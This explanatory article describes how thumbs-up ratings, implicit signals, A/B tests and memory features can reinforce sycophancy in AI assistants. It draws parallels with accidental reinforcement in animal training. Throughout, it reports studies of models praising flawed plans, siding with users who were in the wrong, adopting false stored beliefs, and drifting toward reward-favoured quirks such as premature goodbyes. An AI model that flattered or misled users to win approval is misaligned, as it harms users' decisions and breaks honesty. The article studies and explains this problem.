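# How everyday user feedback can unintentionally reinforce unwanted AI behaviors

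## Background: how user reactions reach a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained to answer people, and that training can draw partly on how people react to the answers. Some of those reactions reward unwanted behavior. Suppose a user pastes in a plan for a mobile dog-grooming business, and the plan's own figures show that each visit costs 55 dollars and brings in 40. The assistant calls the plan bold and well thought out, adds some marketing tips, and doesn't mention the loss. The user gives the reply a thumbs-up.

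The user may have only meant to say thanks for the marketing tips, but the click marks the whole reply as good, including the praise. If many people click the same way and the company trains on the clicks, later versions of the assistant will praise more weak plans. This tendency is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support.

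Three terms from behavior analysis, the study of how consequences shape what animals and people do, make the problem easier to state.

*Reinforcement* is a consequence of a behavior that makes that behavior more frequent. Only the effect matters, so a thumbs-up given out of politeness can reinforce a model's praise just as a sincere one can. Reinforcement is accidental when someone reinforces an unwanted behavior without meaning to reward it.

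In a *contingency*, a consequence is more likely if a behavior occurs than if it does not. If users click thumbs-up on 6 of every 100 replies that praise a plan and on 4 of every 100 that criticize one, a thumbs-up is contingent on praise, even though most replies that praise a plan get no thumbs-up.

*Extinction* is the decline of a learned behavior once the reward that maintained it stops. A dog learns something from every unrewarded attempt, but a deployed model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) stay fixed until the company trains it again. Users therefore can't extinguish a model's behavior just by stopping rewarding it with clicks.

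### What happens in post-training

A company first trains a base model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then turns it into an assistant through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a plain account of post-training for ChatGPT.

Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of good responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. The company gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, and each response receives one or more scores, called reward signals. Training then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with new prompts.

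OpenAI combines many signals: whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they fit the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. In the simplest form the combined reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots$$

where each $r$ is one signal and each $w$ is the weight the company gives it. A signal that slightly favors flattery may do little harm while its weight is small and another signal pulls the other way. Change the weights and the same signal can dominate.

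Training produces too many trial responses for people to rate them all. Companies therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly people would rate a response, and use its predictions as scores. User ratings normally reach the assistant through these predictions. If the users who gave ratings tended to favor praise, the reward model will predict high ratings for praise in conversations those users never had.

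User reactions reach a model by four routes, some of which bypass training. First, companies train on users' ratings. Second, they train on signals inferred from what users do. Third, they compare versions on live users and release the one that does better. Fourth, the assistant adapts to the text of a conversation or to stored notes about the user.

### Training on ratings

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) describe one of these systems in unusual detail in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They worked with the heart, or "Love reaction", that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. They call it an implicit signal, but this report counts it as explicit feedback because users give the rating on purpose.

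A single click does not retrain the model, contrary to common belief. Users left a heart on about 0.1% of messages. The researchers assembled a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, or 100,000. At the original rate, it would take roughly 100 million messages to collect that many hearts. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the reply, and a yes-or-no label for the heart. A fairly small model, with 8 billion weights, learned from these examples to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart.

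Han and colleagues then trained the assistant itself, a model with 70 billion weights, against three reward models, one each for helpfulness, safety and hearts. For each prompt, the assistant wrote four candidate replies, the relevant reward model picked the best, and the assistant learned from that choice. A training run took about 10,000 steps, or one to two days on 256 high-end processors.

A single click in such a system is one label among a hundred thousand positive ones. It does not change the next reply, and any later effect is on the model that everyone uses, with no greater effect for the person who clicked. OpenAI's update schedule gives an idea of the delay. The company released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after it launched the model in May 2024.

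A tendency that many users share remains after averaging. In Meta's data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, since people often send one as they leave. In the version that Han and colleagues trained with the heaviest weight on hearts, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the assistant sometimes said goodbye to people who had not finished talking. Presumably no user who sent a heart wanted that. OpenAI has also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward, notably in the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

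### What the providers' policies allow

Outsiders can learn only part of what each company does with ratings. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Most required users who objected to opt out, and some offered no opt-out.

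Submitting feedback can let a company use chats to improve its models even when the user has opted out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a person who has opted out of training and then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives OpenAI permission to train on the entire conversation. When the "Keep activity" setting is off, Google uses chats to improve its AI models only if the user submits feedback, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying answers, which it updated in October 2026. The feedback includes the last 24 hours of chats and any files in them. Human reviewers may read this material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years.

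Anthropic now describes training on consumer chats as the user's choice. The thumbs buttons work separately. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, clicking one lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and possibly train on it.

Business accounts have the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products unless the organization opts in. Anthropic has the same default for its commercial products, but its article about them, also titled *Is my data used for model training?*, describes an exception for thumbs feedback. One employee's click can therefore allow training on a conversation that the company's contract would otherwise exclude. Owners of Team and Enterprise accounts can switch the rating buttons off, so that setting is worth checking early in an audit.

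All of this concerns permission to use feedback. The phrase "may be used to train" doesn't specify whether a thumbs-up becomes a reward, becomes an item in a test set, or is stored and never used. To learn how feedback is actually used, the public depends on the few published accounts, such as Meta's and OpenAI's.

### Training on what users do

Most people never use the rating buttons, but their judgments can still be inferred from what they do, such as keeping an edit, rephrasing a question, or staying longer. These inferred judgments are called implicit feedback. Han and colleagues list several signals that a company could turn into a reward, including whether the user continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the user returns the next day.

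The dog groomer could therefore give feedback without clicking anything. Asking three cheerful follow-up questions after the assistant's praise would count in favor of that reply. If the assistant had instead calculated the loss per visit, and the groomer had closed the app in dismay, the more useful reply might have received the lower score.

As with ratings, the change reaches everyone who uses the model, but it can arrive much sooner because the data are plentiful. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the coding company Cursor turns user responses into rewards and can ship a new version of its model as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), so no single user's reaction determines how the model changes.

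Companies can get feedback fastest from reactions that come soon after a particular reply. Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals, such as whether people are still using the product weeks later, can be much harder to predict from the text of one response. A company in a hurry has a practical reason to prefer the short-term signal, whichever better reflects what users need.

### Choosing which version to release

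In an A/B test, a company gives some users one version of its product and others a different version, then compares the results. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before it releases an update, and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use.

In this kind of test, user reactions need not enter any training data. The test doesn't change either model, but the company keeps the version that users liked and drops the other. If the versions differ in how much they flatter, a preference for flattery can still affect the product. The users in the test may be a small fraction of the total, but their reactions determine which version everyone gets at the next release. OpenAI describes its opt-out as covering training on a person's content, not as removing the person from these tests.

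In Meta's live test, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to three versions of the model, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. That raised the rate from about 1,000 to about 1,280 hearts per million prompts, a difference too small to notice in any one conversation but very clear across a million.

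A company can also use the reward model to screen new versions of the assistant before live users see them. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in later live tests. The company can therefore reject a version because the reward model, trained on past users' hearts, predicts fewer hearts for it. Han and colleagues recommend doing this only alongside checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because the score alone mostly measures positive tone.

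### Adapting to the conversation and to stored memory

An assistant can also change its behavior toward a user without any change to its weights. The model processes the conversation so far before each reply, so a typed "this is great, you really get my vision" can influence the next answer. The effect stays within that chat unless the product has a memory.

Memory features carry information from one chat to the next. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen et al., 2026) describes the usual design in three operations. The system extracts short notes from past dialogues $D$ into a store, $M = \text{Extract}(D)$. When a new question $q$ arrives, it looks up the related notes, $R(q) = \text{Retrieve}(q, M)$. The model then uses the question and those notes to write its answer, $y = G(q, R(q))$. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen et al., 2026) reports that many commercial assistants use a simpler design, which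 places the notes in the instructions that precede every conversation. ChatGPT may add a note at any turn and Claude at the end of a session, so a user's reaction can influence that user's next chat but not other users' chats.

Much of this is, strictly speaking, cueing rather than reinforcement. A note that the user believes in the grooming business is a cue because it is present before the model responds and makes agreement more likely, even if no reward follows. The experiments below test such cues, mostly stored beliefs and personal details. They do not test the separate, plausible claim that a user's expressions of pleasure accumulate in memory and lead to more flattery.

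The study closest to ordinary use is *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 38 US students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, or with a memory profile built from it.

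| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with full conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

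For three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversation it came from, though the set-up may explain some of the difference. Commercial memory features were not open to outside testing, so Jain and colleagues built the profiles themselves and gave them to the models with an instruction to personalize the answer. They suspect that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Consistent with this, long, unrelated synthetic chats containing nothing about the user also raised the rate, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

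Other researchers plant a mistaken belief and measure how often the model adopts it. Xiang and colleagues asked models factual questions with and without first showing them a plausible but wrong memory, such as a school lesson that the Great Wall is visible from space. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most affected of three models, adding one such memory cut accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2% and raised the share of answers matching the false claim from 24.3% to 52.3%.

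Pulipaka and colleagues report the most alarming figure, a median failure rate of 97.8% across 18 models on their sycophancy cases. It also needs the most discounting, because they used a search procedure to find combinations of memory and question that make models fail, and they counted a case as failed if any one of three replies was sycophantic. GPT-5.2, the best performer, failed 59% of cases by that rule and 36% on a single try. Their control runs are more informative about memory itself. With memory switched off, five of the models still failed about 30% of the cases on average. That baseline may be too high, because the model judging the replies had access to the memories even when the model answering did not.

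In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether notes from a conversation can influence a model more than the full conversation does. They simulated chats in which a user voices a misconception, then gave models either the full chat or notes that a commercial memory system had extracted from it. Counting only questions that a model answered correctly without any context, they measured how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time with the full chat and 41.2% with notes from a system called Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was much weaker on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2 stayed below 4% under all three memory systems.

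Extraction is the likely cause. Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 notes per moral question, about 47 tokens, and notes that short tend to keep the user's claim and lose the assistant's correction. Making the simulated assistant push back against the misconception only lowered Mem0's rate from 43.7% to 42.1%, but when the user conceded the point, the rate fell to 6.9%. Memory also helped when the user had been right and the model initially wrong. In those cases, notes from the three systems led the model to the right answer on 72 to 87% of moral questions.

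These findings are consistent with OpenAI's May 2025 statement that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad increase. The benchmarks pair a mistaken belief with a related question. Most of what an assistant stores about a person is probably more mundane, such as a diet or a job title, and does no harm until the person asks a question where it could distort the answer. For the dog groomer, a note reading "user is launching a mobile grooming business and is excited about it" would be enough to affect the answer the next time money came up.

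## How animal trainers reward unwanted behavior by accident

Pet owners, teachers and police dog handlers were rewarding the wrong behavior long before users could give an AI's bad advice a thumbs-up. Researchers have closely studied these older cases, which have several causes. Sometimes the trainer gives a reward without recognizing it as one. In other cases nobody rewards the unwanted behavior, so taking a reward away won't help.

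### Scolding as a reward

In *Hidden Reinforcers*, the animal trainer Karen Pryor describes a museum curator whose cat kept jumping on the kitchen counters while the curator cooked. Pryor had advised her to give the cat its own perch and train it to sit there. The cat enjoyed the perch but still jumped on the counters. On someone else's advice, the curator sprayed it with water, but after a while it just crouched and stayed where it was. It also began racing around the bedroom after she had gone to bed, knocking things off the bureau and tilting the pictures.

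Pryor concluded that the cat liked being chased. Each time it misbehaved, its owner chased it, and the scolding and the water may have added to the excitement. The curator's second cat preferred petting, which it got by lying down next to her and purring.

This is an anecdote, and nobody tested the diagnosis by changing what the owner did. *Production and Elimination of Disruptive Classroom Behavior by Systematically Varying Teacher's Behavior* (Thomas, Becker and Armstrong, 1968) reports that kind of test in a class of 28 well-behaved children. The teacher varied the amount of approval (praise, smiles, friendly contact) and disapproval (reprimands, physical restraint), while observers recorded the daily behavior of a sample of ten children. Disruption increased every time the teacher withdrew approval. It also increased when the teacher tripled the disapproval, most clearly in noise-making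 and large body movements.

Becker and Thomas also worked on an experiment with first-graders who kept leaving their seats. The teachers were saying "sit down" about 7 times every 20 minutes. When the researchers asked them to say it about 27 times instead, the children stood up more. The children stood up less when the teachers cut back, and praising them for sitting worked better than telling them to sit down.

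The teachers meant their reprimands as punishment, but in those classrooms the reprimands made the behavior more frequent, probably because they came with the teacher's attention. Attention doesn't cause every unwanted behavior, though. One dog may jump up for attention and another for food, so behavior analysts test individual dogs before they choose a treatment.

### Giving in now and then

Pryor once saw a woman whose Newfoundland barked menacingly at her every time she went into the kitchen. The woman kept telling it "No", "Quiet" and "Go lie down", and eventually gave it something to eat. The dog then went away quietly for a while.

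The barking was probably harder to get rid of because it worked only some of the time. Once rewards stop, a behavior that was rewarded occasionally usually lasts longer than one that was rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. One explanation is that the animal can't easily tell that anything has changed. If barking has always produced food, the first refusal is something new. But if each bark has had a one-in-ten chance of producing food, 20 barks in a row will go unrewarded about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$) even while the owner is still giving in. The dog therefore has to bark for much longer before it can tell that the rewards have stopped.

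The woman made the problem worse by giving in only after a long exchange. The dog got food only when it barked for a long time, so in effect she was teaching it to persist. An owner in this position who resolves never to give in again should expect the barking to get worse before it fades.

The dog was also training the woman. Feeding it ended the barking, and the relief made her more likely to feed it the next time. Behavior analysts call this negative reinforcement, because the reward is the removal of something unpleasant. Both got what they wanted in the short run, and both habits grew stronger. Pryor describes leash-pulling in the same way, quoting the trainer Carolyn Clark on the dog's view of it: "That's how you walk your person." When the dog pulls, the owner follows, so the dog pulls again.

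Scolding probably persists for the same reason. A child often sits for a moment when a teacher says "sit down", which rewards the teacher for saying it, even if the child stands up more often over the morning.

A learner can also influence a teacher deliberately. In a 1977 experiment that appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *School & Classroom*, researchers trained a student to show teachers more approval and less disapproval. Three of the four teachers became more approving in return, and all four became less disapproving. The changes largely remained six weeks later.

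### Rewards that arrive by coincidence

The Newfoundland's food depended on its barking, but in B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, food did not depend on the animal's behavior. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food for five seconds at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct ritual. One turned counterclockwise, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

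Skinner thought that each bird became more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food appeared. The next food was then more likely to arrive during the same behavior, which strengthened the habit further. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this explanation as a positive feedback loop. The reinforcement would be coincidental, since the food follows the behavior without depending on it.

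One of Skinner's birds, which got food once a minute, hopped from side to side between meals. After he stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the habit nearly disappeared. Skinner had no comparison bird that got food after every hop, so we can't tell how much the intermittent food contributed to this persistence. When he later extinguished the hopping again and brought the food back, the bird developed a walking habit instead, which fits his view that chance decides the form of the ritual.

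Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure but kept a much closer record, with an observer logging the pigeons' actions second by second. The four birds received food on a timer, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Soon after eating, they turned in circles, flapped their wings or moved along the wall. As the next delivery approached, they nearly always pecked at the wall that held the feeder.

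Their records of the early sessions are hard to reconcile with Skinner's explanation. At first, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the feeder opening than doing anything else. They were also doing this most often when food arrived, so chance rewards should have strengthened it. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, having never pecked in the earlier sessions.

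Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that food arriving at a predictable time usually brings out the feeding behavior natural to the species, even if that behavior has never coincided with food. They did not think this explained every case. One of their birds kept its head in the feeder for many sessions before it began pecking, and other laboratories had seen lasting rituals that involved no pecking.

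In a later passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, Skinner was still "quite sure" of his original observation and said he had repeated it many times. The observation isn't really in dispute, since Staddon and Simmelhag saw rituals too. But they suspected that some of Skinner's were the kind that occurs soon after a meal and rarely coincides with food. Their evidence gives owners good reason not to assume that an animal's strange mealtime habit began with an accidental reward.

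### Cues that give the answer away

A trainer can also accidentally prompt an unwanted behavior. Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans usually failed when he could not see the questioner or the questioner did not know the answer. People who knew the answer made a tiny, involuntary head movement when Hans reached the right number, and he stopped tapping when he saw the movement.

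Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, looked for a similar problem in police work. Eighteen handlers, each with a certified drug or explosives dog, made eight short searches of rooms in a church. The researchers told them that red paper marked the location of a target scent in some of the rooms. In fact they had hidden no drugs or explosives anywhere, so they counted every alert as wrong. (An alert is the signal, such as sitting or barking, that a dog gives when it finds something.)

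The handlers reported 225 alerts. In rooms with red paper, they reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. They also reported more alerts at the paper than at the sausages and tennis balls that the researchers had hidden to tempt the dogs. The paper mostly affected where alerts occurred. The average number of alerts did not differ between conditions, although searches with no alerts were more common without the paper.

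The study angered many handlers, and it has weaknesses. Ensminger and Papet (2011) point out in *Cueing and Probable Cause* that an experimenter briefly carried bags of marijuana and gunpowder into the rooms each day to keep up the deception. The bags might have left some odor, and the researchers apparently ran no searches in rooms where the bags had never been. Leftover odor could help explain why there were so many alerts, but not why they clustered at the paper.

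Ensminger and Papet also object that nobody filmed the searches, and this objection is harder to answer. Without video, no one can tell whether the handlers cued their dogs or simply reported alerts where they expected them. Lit, a former dog handler, agreed that a repeat of the study should use video, according to UC Davis (2011).

DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, filmed their follow-up, which involved 20 professional and 39 sport scent-detection teams. Each team searched three areas, the last of which contained no target. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were exactly two targets in total. Sport handlers who were not told searched the empty area for about 69 seconds longer than those who were, and their dogs looked back at them more often, but false alerts were no more common.

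That result is only weak evidence against handler influence. Handlers in the two groups reported about the same expectation of finding something in the last area, so the instructions may not have changed what they believed. False alerts were also common overall, and 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams made them in the empty area.

A blind test is useful whether the dog or the handler is at fault. NPR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017) describes certification tests that Fred Helfers, a retired police dog handler, designed for a group in the Pacific Northwest. Helfers rolls dice to decide where to put the drugs, and nobody in the room during the test knows the answer. Sometimes several searches in a row have no drugs. Some new teams failed when this happened, and Helfers thinks their handlers kept going around the car until they saw something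 that wasn't there.

Cues do the most harm when a reward follows. If a handler slows down beside a suspicious car, the dog sits, and the handler praises it, the dog can learn to watch the handler instead of searching for drugs. The handler may benefit too, because in most US states an alert from a certified dog gives police the right to search a car, and some departments keep money they seize after an alert.

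### Behavior that drifts toward instinct

Some unwanted behavior grows even though it makes the animal lose its reward. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes recurring problems at Keller and Marian Breland's business, which had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, many of them for shows and advertisements.

Trainers taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, usually four or five coins for each food reward. The pigs learned quickly and at first worked eagerly. Over the following weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coins on the way, push them along the ground with its snout, or toss them in the air. Eventually a pig might need about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and one worked so slowly that it didn't get enough to eat. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

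A raccoon had similar trouble dropping coins into a metal box. It learned to pick up one coin and, after some hesitation, let go of it. When the Brelands required two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing increased even though it earned nothing.

Pigs root for food in the ground, and raccoons rub and wash what they catch. The Brelands concluded that trained behavior tends to shift toward a species' instinctive ways of getting food, which they called *instinctive drift*. Their paper is a report from working trainers, with few counts and no control groups. But accidental reward poorly explains what the pigs and the raccoon did, because the new behavior delayed or prevented the food.

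The Brelands wrote in their paper that conditioning works, but that trainers need to know what an animal is already inclined to do. Even so, some behavior analysts thought the Brelands were abandoning their field. Marian Breland Bailey recalled in remarks published by CattleDog Publishing that Skinner thought so too at first.

### Which of these happen in AI training

Scolding an AI assistant can similarly reinforce its mistakes if a company rewards replies that keep a conversation going. Suppose the dog groomer from the earlier example notices that the assistant got the fuel costs wrong and sends three angry messages to have them corrected. Those messages count in favor of the faulty reply, much as telling the first-graders to "sit down" encouraged them to stand.

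A trainer has to discover what an animal finds rewarding, whereas the company decides how to calculate a model's reward. If the score takes account of the mood of the user's next message, anger can count against the model's reply. An auditor with access to the scoring formula can check whether anger raises or lowers the score, though a reward model is harder to inspect because it is itself a trained neural network.

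Coincidence matters much less for a model than Skinner thought it did for his pigeons, because companies pool so many ratings. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 5% of replies whether or not the replies contain praise. A company that samples 100 replies with praise and 100 without will still usually see some difference between the two rates. Its typical size is the standard error,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{100}} \approx 0.031$$

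where $p$ is the thumbs-up rate and $n$ is the number of replies of each kind. That is about three percentage points from luck alone. With a million replies of each kind, it falls to about 0.03 points.

Luck can still matter in rare situations. If only a few hundred rated conversations concern the budgets of pet businesses, a reward model may learn a false pattern from them by chance. It then adds the same undeserved points whenever the pattern appears, so what began as a random error consistently affects the reward during training.

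When a harmless feature regularly accompanies whatever earns the reward, training reinforces that feature too, and more data won't fix the problem. The editorial *Working Dogs* describes medical detection dogs whose performance dropped sharply. Guest and colleagues traced the drop to the urine samples used in initial training. The dogs had been picking the right sample partly by whether someone had put a test strip in it. The goodbyes in Meta's experiment were a similar case.

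Praise might get more thumbs-up for any of these reasons, or because users like praise. The company can first check a new set of ratings, since a fluke probably won't appear twice. If the pattern reappears, the company can show one group of users a reply with praise and a similar group the same reply without it. A difference in ratings would mean that users are rewarding the praise itself. If the ratings don't differ, the praise was probably getting credit for something that often came with it, such as useful marketing tips.

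Ordinary ratings make this hard to see because each one covers a whole reply. A neuroscientist who has spent 20 years training rats and mice discusses the problem in *Alignment Fine-Tuning*. An animal rewarded at the end of a sequence may not know which action earned the reward, so trainers mark the right moment with a click or a beep. The groomer's thumbs-up has no such marker, so it rewards the praise along with the tips. Delay is less of a problem than it is with animals, because the company stores each rating with its reply and can still match them if training happens months later.

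The partial reinforcement effect, which comes from giving in only now and then, doesn't carry over to AI assistants. Users of Meta AI rarely gave hearts, but Meta's reward model could score every candidate reply during training, so the reward did not have to be intermittent. The effect also concerns an animal that keeps learning while its efforts fail, which a deployed model does not do.

Detection dogs are a better comparison. A user who writes "I'm so excited about this plan" gives the assistant a cue before it answers, and then rates the answer. The user may be rewarding the assistant for confirming a hope, like a handler who expects drugs and praises the dog for an alert. Blind testing can also be used with assistants if the tester asks about the plan without revealing whose it is or which answer would be welcome.

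A model also has tendencies before anyone rates its replies, but they come from human writing, not from evolution. People often encourage each other politely in writing, so a model may well praise a weak plan before any training on user feedback. Ratings then act on what the model already tends to write. Staddon and Simmelhag similarly distinguished the sources of new behavior in animals from the way reinforcement selects from it.

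The Brelands' pigs are a poor guide to how training changes an AI model. The pigs rooted more even though they got less food as a result, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights toward higher scores, so a habit that consistently lowers the total score should become less common. An auditor can learn more by testing the version of the model from just before it was trained on user feedback. If that version already flatters people, removing the thumbs-up data will solve only part of the problem.

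Much of the advice to pet owners is to be consistent, but an individual chatbot user has much less influence over the chatbot's behavior than an owner has over a pet's. A dog learns from the few people it lives with, and it can learn to beg only from the one who gives in. A chatbot user who never rewards flattery still encounters the habits that other users have rewarded.

A dog and its owner train each other, but this works differently with an AI model because companies update its weights in batches. During a chat, the user may learn that an upbeat pitch gets a warmer answer, while the model's weights don't change.

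An AI model also has no equivalent of hunger. Skinner kept his pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight so that food would work as a reward, and a dog that has just had plenty of attention may stop demanding it for a while. But a model's ten-thousandth flattering reply can score as high as its first, so any limit on the flattery has to come from other reward signals or from how the company runs the training.

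## What each kind of user reaction measures and misses

When the dog groomer clicks thumbs-up on the assistant's praise, the company learns that the reply pleased someone. When the groomer copies the marketing tips into a document, the company learns that someone had a use for them. Neither reaction records whether the reply helped the groomer, which is what the company wants to know. Each kind of reaction comes from a different set of people and leaves out something different, so an audit should establish early which kinds of reaction a product uses.

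### Choosing between two replies

In a side-by-side choice, a user or a paid rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. The choice measures which reply looks better when read. Because the same person judges both, it hardly matters how generous or harsh that person is. But a choice between two bad replies looks the same in the data as a choice between two good ones.

Early evidence that people reward agreement came from choices of this kind. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers had picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature counted:

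$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if reply A shows more of feature $i$, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they show it equally. The weight $\alpha_i$ is the feature's influence, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. If the replies don't differ on any feature, each gets a probability of 50%.

No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most influential features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised the probability. In a separate test, people tended to prefer replies that corrected a user's mistake over well-written replies that confirmed it, but not reliably.

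Six points is a small preference, although training can enlarge it. The features predicted 71.3% of choices that the statistical model had not seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data, so they probably captured most of what was predictable. The result is still a correlation, and replies that match the user's views may also share some other quality that GPT-4 wasn't asked about. The crowd workers also had little at stake, unlike a person asking about their own business.

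### Rating one reply

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down shows whether a reply pleased or annoyed someone enough to click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give this kind of feedback.

Experiments can avoid that by asking every participant for a rating. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this with 2,405 people in three experiments. They first tested how common sycophancy was in 11 models, including GPT-4o. The models' replies to requests for advice endorsed the user's actions 48% more often than people's replies did. For Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

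In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of those disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that did one or the other. Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and trusted the model more when it endorsed them.

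Those replies made people less willing to mend the dispute. People who got them felt more in the right than people who got criticism, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair things, by 10% in the live chats and by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes. These figures come from survey answers, but the letters that participants wrote to the other person showed a similar pattern. Participants apologized or admitted fault in about 75% of letters after criticism, compared with 50% after endorsement.

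Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Many seem to have thought they were getting an impartial opinion, so a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that the user knowingly chose comfort over the truth. People rated the same text lower if they believed an AI had written it, but it changed their view of the conflict just as much. A reply can therefore get a lower rating without having less influence.

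Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers often mistook replies meant to be neutral for approval. So the experiments didn't measure how people would rate a reply that was kind about the effort but frank about the mistake. An assistant that told the groomer "the tips are good, but you lose 15 dollars a visit" might get quite good ratings.

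### What thumbs miss in real conversations

The closest look at real ratings comes from Anthropic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An automated classifier flagged conversations with *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs, take over the user's moral judgments, or take over decisions and actions that depended on the user's values. The researchers then compared the share of ratings that were thumbs-up in the flagged conversations with the share in the whole sample.

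Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three received a thumbs-up more often than average. This held across subject areas, so it isn't simply because users rate some subjects, such as relationship advice, more favorably.

Some conversations also contained signs that the harm had already happened. Among these, ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or accepted someone else's judgment as their own. These users had often noticed the harm. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Users can report a harm with a thumbs-down if they recognize it before rating, but those who have been misled without realizing it have no reason to.

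The study can't show what the same users would have thought of a better reply, and each rating covered a whole conversation. The severe cases are also rare. Even the most common of the three, severe potential for false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations in ordinary Claude traffic. User approval also doesn't necessarily carry over directly into the reward. When the researchers used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the rate of disempowering replies didn't change much. The reward model didn't clearly favor these replies as the users' ratings did, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

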